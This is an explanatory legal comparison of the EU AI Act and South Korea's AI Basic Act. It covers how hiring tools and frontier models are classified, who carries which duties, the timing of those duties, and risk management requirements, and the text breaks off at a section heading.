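# Risk management duties for high-risk, high-impact and frontier AI in the EU and South Korea: documentation, explanation and human oversight

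## The two laws, their vocabulary and their dates

The European Union and South Korea each have a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) that covers every industry. Both laws require some of the companies that build or supply AI to manage its risks, keep records, explain its results and have people oversee it. Most countries, including most of the leading AI countries, instead have separate rules for, say, banks, hospitals or employers. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists the United States (at federal level), China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India among the countries that regulate AI use by use, and Peru and Vietnam among the few that have passed general laws.

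The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. The law firm Cooley notes that it applies to companies anywhere if they put AI on the EU market or if people in the EU use the output. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet a long list of requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties only, and the fourth covers all other systems, which the Act mostly does not regulate. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other firms build their products.

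The Korean AI Basic Act, sometimes called the AI Framework Act, passed the National Assembly on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it is industrial policy. The official English article list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which administers the Act, has seventeen articles on developing the technology and the industry and ten on ethics and trust. The main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36. The Act bans no practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

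Risk duties fall on three kinds of AI:

- **High-risk AI systems** are an EU category with two ways in. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III of the Act), which includes hiring, education and credit, or if it serves as a safety part of a product that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), such as a medical device.
- **High-impact AI** is the Korean counterpart. It means AI in one of ten listed areas, from drinking water to loan review and hiring, that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.
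- **Frontier AI** is the most capable AI of its time, and both laws pick it out mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The EU presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations. Korea's Article 32 starts at 10^26, ten times higher, and the Korean rules add two further conditions, about state-of-the-art technology and breadth of impact.

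### One hiring tool and four parties

Park's example helps clarify the rest of the vocabulary. Firm A builds a tool that screens job applicants, and Firm B resells it unchanged. Employer C uses it to fill a vacancy, and D applies for the job.

Under the EU AI Act, A is the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. B is a *distributor*, with light duties. C is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses AI in its own work, and D is an *affected person*. A and C both have high-risk duties, which exist largely to protect D. The Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

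The Korean Act regulates a single category, the *AI business operator*. This covers development operators, who develop and provide AI, and use operators, who provide products or services that run on a developer's AI. On the Ministry's reading, A is both, B is a use operator, and C is neither. C is a *user*, the Act's term for anyone who receives an AI product or service. So A and B owe most of their duties to C, the company that bought the tool. Only the article on impact assessment addresses people like D, whom the tool may turn down. Park thinks this is a plain mistake about how risk regulation works, since environmental law protects everyone affected by pollution, not just the factory's customers.

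### How Korea borrowed the European model

The Korean government had an AI law on its agenda by December 2019, before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021. When that proposal appeared, the Ministry asked outside experts for their views. Park, one of these experts, advised against copying it, arguing that a single set of rules would apply fairness standards to safety problems and safety requirements to questions of rights. The Ministry still adopted the general design, in a milder form.

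According to Park, the Ministry wanted a law quickly and wanted AI within its own jurisdiction. It also needed the votes of progressive lawmakers, and the civic groups close to them were asking for European-style safeguards. The Ministry's AI division descends from the old telecommunications regulator, which had already extended its reach from post to carriers to internet platforms. Park took part in the process and later chaired a group drafting amendments to the Act, and other participants might describe the motives differently. The sequence of events is easier to check. Lawmakers filed eleven bills in the 2020–2024 Assembly, and in February 2023 a subcommittee approved a merged version that contained a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to it, and the bill lapsed with the session. The next Assembly started again with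 nineteen bills, dropped the principle, and merged the bills on 26 November 2024.

During that merger "high-risk AI" became "high-impact AI". The new term follows Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that, according to Park, strongly influenced the Korean drafting. The Canadian bill expired on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the Korean Assembly had passed its own law. The change of term seems to make very little practical difference, since both laws start from a list of sensitive areas and then consider how serious the effect on people may be.

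The Korean Act's provision on frontier AI, Article 32, has a different origin. Park traces it to the declarations of the Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) AI summits and, in part, to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

### The layers below each law

Neither statute is detailed enough to follow on its own. In the EU, the Regulation and its annexes bind companies directly, and the Commission can add to them through delegated acts, which are also binding. Commission guidelines only interpret the Regulation. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply. The Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, carries less weight. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the amending law usually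 known as the Omnibus, states in its recitals that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on a code to show compliance if the code has passed an official adequacy assessment.

Below its statute, Korea has a presidential Enforcement Decree, then ministerial notices with the details, then guidelines. The decree is binding, while the guidelines are advisory. The notice on high-impact AI falls between the two, because Article 34 requires the Minister to publish the details of each required measure but only allows the Minister to "recommend" that operators comply with them. The Ministry assigned four public agencies to draft the guidelines. The National Information Society Agency was assigned what counts as high-impact, the Telecommunications Technology Association operators' duties and transparency, the AI Safety Institute frontier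 safety, and the Korea Information Society Development Institute impact assessment.

Much of the substance is in the decree and guidelines under the Act. A guideline, not the statute, moved employer C from the regulated group to the protected one. Park's central complaint is that the Ministry used rulemaking to change the logic of an Act it did not want to reopen in the Assembly. The Ministry published drafts in September 2025, but the final decree came out only on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, and the final guidelines came out the next day.

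In Brussels the trouble was the reverse. The statute had been ready since 2024 and the layers beneath it were missing.

### When the duties apply

| Date | Law | What starts or ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU | First eight bans; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 22 January 2026 | Korea | The Act and its Enforcement Decree; a grace period of at least one year on fines and most investigations |
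| 2 August 2026 | EU | Powers to enforce the general-purpose model duties; transparency duties for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Ninth ban (sexual deepfakes and child abuse material); marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| January 2027 | Korea | Earliest end of the grace period |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring |
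| 2 August 2028 | EU | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | EU | Last date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The frontier duties are therefore the furthest along in Europe. 이 and 남 (2026) reported in August, in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*, that the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models had taken effect. The Omnibus did not change that part of the timetable.

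The amendment postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that technical standards were late, and that member states were late in setting up the authorities and checking procedures the rules depend on. Companies would have had to prove compliance without the benchmarks for proving it, and the legislators judged that keeping the original dates did not justify the cost. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026) and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published the text on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

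According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with a limit of six or twelve months from that decision. Parliament and Council both rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the December 2027 date applies even if the standards are not ready.

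If firm A lawfully sells one copy of its screening tool before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling copies of the same type and model after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. If A significantly changes the design, the full set of duties applies. Software vendors change their products often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, though much will depend on what counts as "significant". If the customer is a public authority, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

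### What else the Omnibus changed

Several other amendments affect the same four parties. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual. This noticeably softens the duty for employer C, whose recruiters read the tool's scores.

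The new Article 4a lets A use data that EU privacy law normally prohibits it from using, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to check whether the tool disadvantages one group. A may do this only where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and where other data, such as synthetic data, would not suffice. A must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The previous rule gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also gives it to C, but C has no duty to use it.

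The Omnibus also reduces some of the paperwork. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a new class of "small mid-cap" companies may now use simplified technical documentation. These companies are too big to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. The Commission had also wanted to exempt providers from registering a system when they judge for themselves that a listed use poses no significant risk. Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

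For AI inside products, the legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into its own sectoral law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product rules already protect people well enough to take precedence over parts of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office is now the sole supervisor, with exceptions, of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. If A belonged to a group that trained its own large model, the AI Office would supervise A instead of a national authority.

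### The Korean grace period

Korea was also unready, but the Ministry let the duties start on time and suspended most of the consequences for breaching them. In April 2025 a group of lawmakers had proposed delaying the Act's enforcement by three years, but the bill found too little support in committee. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes a grace period of at least one year, during which the Ministry will generally refrain from fact-finding investigations and fines. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists damage to the nation. The law firm Shin & Kim reads the suspension as also covering corrective orders.

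It is unclear how long the grace period will last. The IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical piece from an association of privacy professionals, calls it "multi-year" and quotes Ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The Ministry has committed only to the one-year minimum. The comparison with a moratorium is fair for penalties, but the legal position differs from Europe's. Firm A has no high-risk duties in the EU until December 2027. In Korea, if its tool counts as high-impact, A has owed a risk management plan since 22 January 2026 and is already in breach without one, even though an inspection is unlikely.

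The Korean text may well change before the fines begin. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported a first round of amendments in force from 21 July 2026, on public purchasing of AI and support for people who have difficulty using it. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August. One of them would extend high-impact AI beyond hiring to software that assigns people to posts and hands out their work. Separately, the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy instructed the Ministry, in an action plan finalised in February 2026, to prepare amendments that fix the Act's structural flaws. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, covered a November seminar in Seoul where a practising lawyer was still asking for clearer rules on which companies the Act regulates and which personnel decisions it covers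 besides hiring.

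## Deciding whether a system is covered and who carries the duties

Before firm A does any compliance work, it has to determine whether its screening tool is in a regulated category, and then which duties belong to A and which to its reseller or customers. Under both laws, the company makes the initial classification. For a hiring tool, the EU test is long but gives a fairly clear answer. The Korean test is short, but its result may depend on how A's customers run their personnel departments.

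### The EU test for high-risk systems

Article 6 of the EU AI Act sets out both routes into the high-risk category. Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. If the manufacturer may certify the product without an outside body, the AI system does not become high-risk by this route.

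The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a list of specific uses, and a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is one of them. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The entry for recruitment covers targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so A's tool is on the list. A separate entry covers deciding on promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks according to a worker's behaviour or traits, and monitoring performance.

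Article 6(3) lets some of these systems out again. A system in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions holds. In a personnel department they might look like this:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
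- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter that a recruiter has drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is a check on whether one recruiter rejects far more people than the others do.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating CVs or indexing them for search.

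None of this helps A, because under the same paragraph a system in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling, a definition the AI Act takes from the EU's general data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A tool that scores applicants on how well they are likely to do the job is a clear example.

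The exceptions need this limit because a vendor could describe almost any ranking as "preparatory" on the grounds that a recruiter looks at it before rejecting anyone. But if the tool ranks D 180th out of 200, the recruiter may never open D's file, and the ranking has in effect made the decision. The exceptions therefore work best for software that handles documents without assessing the people who sent them. Some cases will be borderline. A program that copies each applicant's years of experience into a spreadsheet probably does not evaluate anyone, but one that also sorts the applicants by "fit" probably does.

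A provider can decide for itself that an exception applies, but it must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to the authorities if they request it.

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on these judgements, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, three and a half months late. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification, and that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026.

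The European Commission (2026) states in its draft guidelines that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them, and Secure Privacy concludes that a company whose classification contradicts them needs to document its reasons.

### The Korean test for high-impact AI

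A system counts as high-impact only if it operates in one of the ten areas listed in Article 2 and is likely to significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, or to put them at risk. Park sorts the areas into uses that affect people's rights, such as hiring, credit and schooling, and uses that affect their safety, such as power, water and transport. The statutory definition does not depend on whether a person makes the final decision.

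That condition comes from the Ministry's January 2026 guideline on what counts as high-impact. The table compares the statute with the guideline, as Park summarises them.

| Area in Article 2 | What the guideline counts as high-impact |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water | Fully automated water supply |
| Healthcare delivery | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
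| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigation or arrest | Certain uses |
| Judgements with a significant effect on individual rights or obligations, such as hiring and loan review | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, certain facilities and systems |
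| Decisions by public bodies | Eligibility, ranking and costs in certain fully automated public services |
| Student evaluation before university | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

Full automation is thus a condition for some uses but not others. A bank's loan tool can be high-impact even if a loan officer signs the decision, provided that the AI significantly affects the review. A hiring tool cannot be high-impact if a person signs the decision, although the statute mentions hiring and loan review in the same phrase. Park's summary lists no automation condition for school assessment.

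The Enforcement Decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. The Ministry acknowledged that few systems currently qualify as high-impact other than self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive without a person ready to take over. It described the rules as aimed at future risks.

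Under Article 33 of South Korea's Act, an AI business operator must review in advance whether its AI is high-impact. "If necessary", it may ask the Minister for confirmation, and the Minister must answer and may set up an expert committee for advice. Article 6 of the EU Act has no equivalent. A provider in Europe makes its own assessment and learns whether an authority agrees only if the authority reviews the system. An official answer before launch could be very useful to a small vendor.

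But the Minister can only classify the facts that A supplies, and under the guideline A does not control the most important one, which is whether a person approves the tool's decisions. Suppose A sells identical copies of its tool to two employers. One has a recruiter approve every rejection, and the other lets the software send rejections automatically. Read literally, the guideline makes only the second copy high-impact. In the EU, both copies have the same intended purpose and the same classification.

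### What a human decision-maker changes

If employer C puts a recruiter at the end of the process, the tool no longer counts as high-impact AI under the Korean Act. A then no longer owes a risk management plan, an explanation plan or the human oversight that Article 34 requires. Oddly, this means that in hiring, the duty to have a person oversee the AI applies only where no person makes the decision. Where a recruiter does make it, the Act does not require that the recruiter be competent, have enough time, or be free to disagree with the software.

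The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A must design the tool so that people can oversee it, and C must assign suitable people to do so. C can comply by adding a recruiter, but this does not take the tool out of the high-risk category.

The contrast is slightly less sharp than this suggests, because the EU exceptions also depend on how much the AI influences the decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists the role of human oversight among the topics of the Commission's draft guidelines. However, the EU condition depends on what the software contributes, and a person who merely approves its output does not reduce that contribution. The profiling rule excludes A's tool from these exceptions in any case.

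At the Seoul seminar in November 2026, according to 김, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee argued that a system can still be hard to classify when a person makes the final decision. If an employee consults an AI-generated score, someone has to establish how much it affected the result, and Kang wanted clearer criteria for that. The guideline is only advisory, so a court could hold that a ranking that recruiters nearly always follow meets the statutory test. Until a court does, vendors have a reason to recommend that customers keep a person in the process, even if that person does little.

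### Measuring a model

Annex III does not work for large general-purpose models, because a model that can do almost anything has no single intended purpose to look up. Both laws start from training compute instead. Outsiders rarely know the exact figure, but there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words or other data it trains on. For each token, each parameter is used in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token.

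Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just over a third of Korea's threshold of 10^26. With the same 400 billion parameters, the model would reach the EU threshold at about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the Korean threshold at about 42 trillion. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate for these models should count only the active parameters. If 40 billion of the 400 billion were active, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

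The thresholds also work differently. In the EU, a model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk and normally falls under the frontier duties. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also bring a model below the threshold under these duties by designating it, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users.

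In Korea, reaching the compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient. Article 32 refers only to the amount of computation, but the Enforcement Decree adds two conditions that must also be met. The system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and it must pose enough risk that it could have a broad and significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. However, the Korean rule covers AI systems in general, so a very large specialised system could fall under it, whereas the EU rule covers only general-purpose models.

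No Korean model had reached 10^26 when Park wrote in early 2026. Park cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but calls such figures speculative. So the Korean rule initially applied to only a few American companies.

Park also thinks the threshold needs rethinking, because models now gain much of their ability from computation done while answering a question, which training compute does not measure. The same objection applies to the EU's threshold, but the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below it. A Korean bill would create a similar power. 안 reported that Kim Seong-won and nine other lawmakers proposed on 3 August 2026 letting the state designate high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety.

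If A builds its screening tool on another company's general-purpose model, the EU Act regulates the tool and the model separately. A is the provider of a high-risk system, and the other company has the duties that apply to its model. The Korean guidelines do not settle whether a general-purpose model itself falls under the high-impact rules when someone uses it for hiring.

### Dividing the duties between A, B, C and D

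The table shows who carries each duty. It assumes that A's tool is high-risk in the EU, and high-impact in Korea because a customer lets it reject applicants automatically. The Korean column follows the Ministry's interpretation.

| Party | EU AI Act | Korean AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Provider: classifies the tool and has the full set of design and documentation duties | Development operator and use operator: all the high-impact duties |
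| B, reseller | Distributor: checks the conformity marking, holds back non-compliant systems, cooperates with authorities | Use operator: most of the high-impact duties, plus an effort to assess impact on rights |
| C, employer | Deployer: follows the instructions, assigns oversight, monitors the tool in use | User: no duties, and the main beneficiary of A's and B's |
| D, applicant | Affected person, whom the duties of A and C protect | Affected person, whom only the impact assessment addresses |

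B's workload differs the most. Park reproduces the 23-item checklist from the Ministry's guideline on operators' duties. A is responsible for all 23 items, B for 19, and C, the only party that runs the tool on applicants, for none. B's items include risk analysis, testing, monitoring, standards for human involvement, and staff training. The four items B is not responsible for include algorithm design and the summary of training data.

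Park thinks this puts the duties on companies that cannot perform them. The guideline expects developers to monitor the system in real time after the sale, inspect it regularly and collect feedback, but a developer that does not also operate the system has no direct contact with the people being assessed. Developers must also give use operators information and training, which is hard if they have published an open-weight model that anyone can download. B, often a start-up, has to assess how the tool will affect people's rights before it knows how a customer will use it, and Park calls the result an imaginary assessment.

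### When a modifier becomes the provider

Companies rebrand, retrain and repurpose software, so a law that assigns duties by role needs a rule for when the roles change. Article 25 of the EU Act supplies one. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
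- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the requirements) and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If B sells the tool as "B Recruit", B becomes the provider. If C retrains the tool on records of its own past hires, C may well become the provider too, unless A planned for and assessed such retraining.

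The change of purpose is probably the easiest to trigger by accident. Suppose C never buys A's tool and instead uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. The chatbot was not a high-risk system when C subscribed to it, but C has given it a purpose listed in Annex III. C may therefore have taken on the duties of a manufacturer while considering itself an ordinary customer.

Once someone else becomes the provider of a particular system, the original provider no longer counts as its provider. It must still cooperate and give the new provider the information and technical access needed, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

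As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example above, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

Korea has no counterpart to Article 25. According to Park, neither the statute nor the guidelines explain who takes over the duties after a substantial change to a system or its purpose. If C repurposes a chatbot for hiring in Seoul, the developer did not offer it for that use, and C is only a user under the Ministry's interpretation.

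### Users and affected persons

The Korean Act requires a plan to protect "users" (Article 34) and notice to "users" (Article 31). Since the Ministry counts deployers as users, the protected parties include hospitals, railway companies and employers, while patients, passengers and job applicants have to rely on the impact assessment. The Act imposes only a duty to "endeavor" to carry out that assessment, and the Ministry cannot issue orders or fines for skipping it.

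Beyond the comparison with environmental law, Park argues that the Ministry has borrowed a model from telecommunications law whose reasons do not hold for AI. Telecoms law protects customers, including businesses, because a network operator may control a facility they cannot do without. A company that sells hiring software seldom has such power over an employer, and the employer can protect itself in the contract. The guideline nevertheless expects AI operators to make efforts to compensate users after an incident, which ordinary contract law already covers. Even a developer that has done excellent work on fairness to applicants must do additional work for the benefit of employers.

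In its guidelines, the Ministry partly accepts this point. Where the user is not the person the AI affects, it recommends that operators design the user protection plan with affected persons in mind, seek their opinions every quarter or half-year, and assess how well the system protects their rights. Following these recommendations would help D, but they have no clear basis in the Act, and a company that protected only its customers could argue that it had complied.

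The Ministry's reasons for its reading are known mainly through Park's account. Business groups and legal scholars feared a burden on every industry at once, since nearly any company might use AI in one of the ten areas. Several of those areas already had their own regulators. Other governments were moving towards lighter rules, and the Korean government wanted the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

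The first of these reasons is stronger than Park's criticism suggests. The Korean statute gives all operators the same list of duties, whereas Article 26 of the EU Act has a shorter list for companies that only use AI. If the Ministry had classed every employer that uses a screening tool as an operator, each would have faced duties written mainly for developers. Excluding employers altogether was a crude way to avoid this, but the Ministry could not easily have created a shorter list of duties through a guideline.

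A court might not accept the reading. The Act describes use operators as those who provide products or services "by use of" AI. Park argues that this phrase fits deployers better than developers or resellers, and that the lawmakers who modelled the Act on the EU's most likely had deployers in mind. On Park's reading, employer C would be a use operator, but B might not be.

Civic groups want a stricter law and Park wants a lighter one, but both have made the same complaint about applicants like D and evidently agree that the Act protects the wrong party. In a joint statement in September 2025, the groups called for protecting citizens affected by AI, and the day after the Act took effect they accused it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights.

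### A bank that builds its own tool

The gap is widest when an organisation builds an AI system only for its own use. At the November seminar, Kang gave the example of a hypothetical bank that develops an AI system and uses it to screen loan applications. Because the service it provides to customers is the loan, the bank could argue that it does not "provide" AI and is neither a development operator nor a use operator. It would then have no high-impact duties and no duty to tell applicants that an AI had assessed them. Kang objected that people who do not know about the AI cannot challenge its result or seek a remedy.

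Kang argued only that the law's wording could be read to exempt such a bank, and that lawmakers should rule out that reading. The reading has some official support. Park reports that, under the Ministry's guideline, those who use AI internally to develop products or services for their own business are not use operators. The same guideline lists certain loan reviews as high-impact. So the bank's system may be high-impact and yet have no one who owes the duties. If the bank had bought an identical system from a vendor, the vendor would owe them, though the risk to applicants would be the same.

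EU law avoids this problem by defining "provider" to include a company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use. The bank would be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties, as would an employer that writes its own screening software.

Kang also questioned where the Korean category ends. The statute refers to judgements "such as" hiring and loan review, and companies cannot tell whether that includes setting insurance premiums, automated investment, or personnel decisions after hiring. Annex III settles more of these cases because it lists specific uses. It includes pricing for life and health insurance, for example, but not automated investment. Kang reported that some Korean companies are considering their own "medium-risk" class for services that could harm consumers but may not be high-impact.

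### Amendments in preparation

Item 34 of Korea's AI Action Plan (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026) is the most detailed official list of proposed changes to the Act and its rules. The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which produced the plan, first considered postponing the Act, then settled for amending it later as the second-best option. It separated changes to rules, which the Ministry can make by itself, from changes to the statute.

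The Ministry is to use the decree and guidelines to distinguish kinds of "user" by context, state that general-purpose models are not high-impact AI, and settle who is responsible after a major modification or a change of purpose. It is also to lighten the duties of use operators, simplify the paperwork, and adjust the rules for open-weight models. The Council wants the Act to replace "user" with "affected person" as the protected party, divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and deployers, and limit a developer's responsibility for what others do downstream. In the longer run, nine ministries and agencies, from transport to financial services, are to update their own laws, which would then take precedence over the AI Basic Act where they overlap.

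These changes would bring Korea's division of duties much closer to Europe's. The plan is not independent support for Park's analysis, because Park belongs to the Council and chaired the subcommittee whose draft served as the prototype for Item 34. The list also omits the full-automation condition. If the Assembly made D the protected party but the guideline stayed the same, D would still have no protection under the high-impact rules whenever a recruiter signed the rejection.

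The bill on AI in personnel management has a similar limit. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers want the high-impact category to include AI that significantly influences job placement, work allocation and personnel management, for employees and for people who provide labour without being employees. Much of this is already in Annex III. The bill would widen the category, but the employer who makes these decisions would still have no duties unless the definition of an operator also changes.

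이나연 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that the Ministry set up a 50-person study group on the AI Basic Act in late March, with separate divisions for scholars, industry and civil society. In September a smaller working group began turning the discussions into clauses, and the Ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter of 2026. Where the divisions disagree sharply, the working group has considered writing alternative versions of a clause.

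On 6 November the Presidential Council adopted principles for all AI legislation, after lawmakers had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and that rules for business should clarify existing standards rather than add duties. There is an exception for misuse of AI that endangers life, physical safety or fundamental rights in ways that existing law cannot handle. Replacing "user" with "affected person" fits these principles if it only corrects a drafting mistake, but to employer C, which currently has no duties, the change could look like a new duty.

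## Identifying, judging and reducing the risks of a high-risk or high-impact system

Once firm A knows that its screening tool is high-risk, it has to work out how the tool could harm people, reduce those risks, and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to sell the tool. Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets out this process in ten paragraphs. Article 34 of the Korean Act covers it in one line, which requires operators of high-impact AI to "formulate and operate a risk management plan". The Ministry's notice and guideline add much of the missing detail, and the two processes look similar on paper. They differ most in testing and in what happens after the sale. The EU requires a company to set its limits before it tests, and only the EU requires employers to report problems to the developer after the sale.

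### The duty in each law

The Omnibus changed when the EU duty starts but not its content. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendments. It describes a "continuous iterative process" that runs for the whole life of the system. The provider repeatedly identifies and analyses the risks, estimates their seriousness, adds any that emerge once customers are using the system, and takes measures against them. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. A company that already has to run risk management under another EU law, as banks do, may combine the two processes.

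*Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, a 2025 table by the Future of Privacy Forum, gives only the statutory line on risk management in Korea. The Ministry's notice and guideline add more detail. Under Article 4 of the notice, the plan must include a risk management policy and an organisation to carry it out. The company must follow the plan at every stage of the AI's life, review it periodically and keep a record of changes. The Ministry's guideline on operators' duties divides these requirements into eight items. It cites the matching paragraph of Article 9 of the EU AI Act beside most of them, so the resemblance is deliberate.

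| Step | EU Article 9 | Korean guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A documented process for the system's whole life | A plan for identifying, analysing, evaluating and handling risks |
| Identification | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Risks to life, physical safety and fundamental rights, in development and in use |
| Analysis | Risks in intended use and under foreseeable misuse | Severity and frequency, and which groups gain or lose |
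| Handling | Design, then controls, then information and training | Remove, mitigate, monitor or accept |
| Improvement | Regular review, with data from use | Reassessment after each measure, with changes to the policy |
| Organisation | Nothing in this article | A responsible unit or person, who works with legal, privacy and security staff |
| Information | To deployers | To resellers and users |

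The guideline's wording is often softer than the table suggests. For example, developers must "make efforts" to identify risks and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Because the guideline is advisory, Korean law clearly requires only that a company have a plan, use it and make someone responsible for it. The Ministry would probably struggle to act against a company just because its plan was thin.

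In Korea the reseller B shares this duty with A, but B's part is lighter under the Enforcement Decree than the Ministry's checklist implies. If A has taken the required measures on risk management, explanation and user protection, and B has not significantly changed what the tool does, the decree treats B as having taken them too. Under the guideline, a company that builds a high-impact system on someone else's general-purpose model has significantly changed the model's purpose, and so becomes a development operator. This partly fills the gap Park found in the Korean rules on changes of purpose, but it does not cover an employer that repurposes a chatbot for its own hiring.

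### Finding the risks

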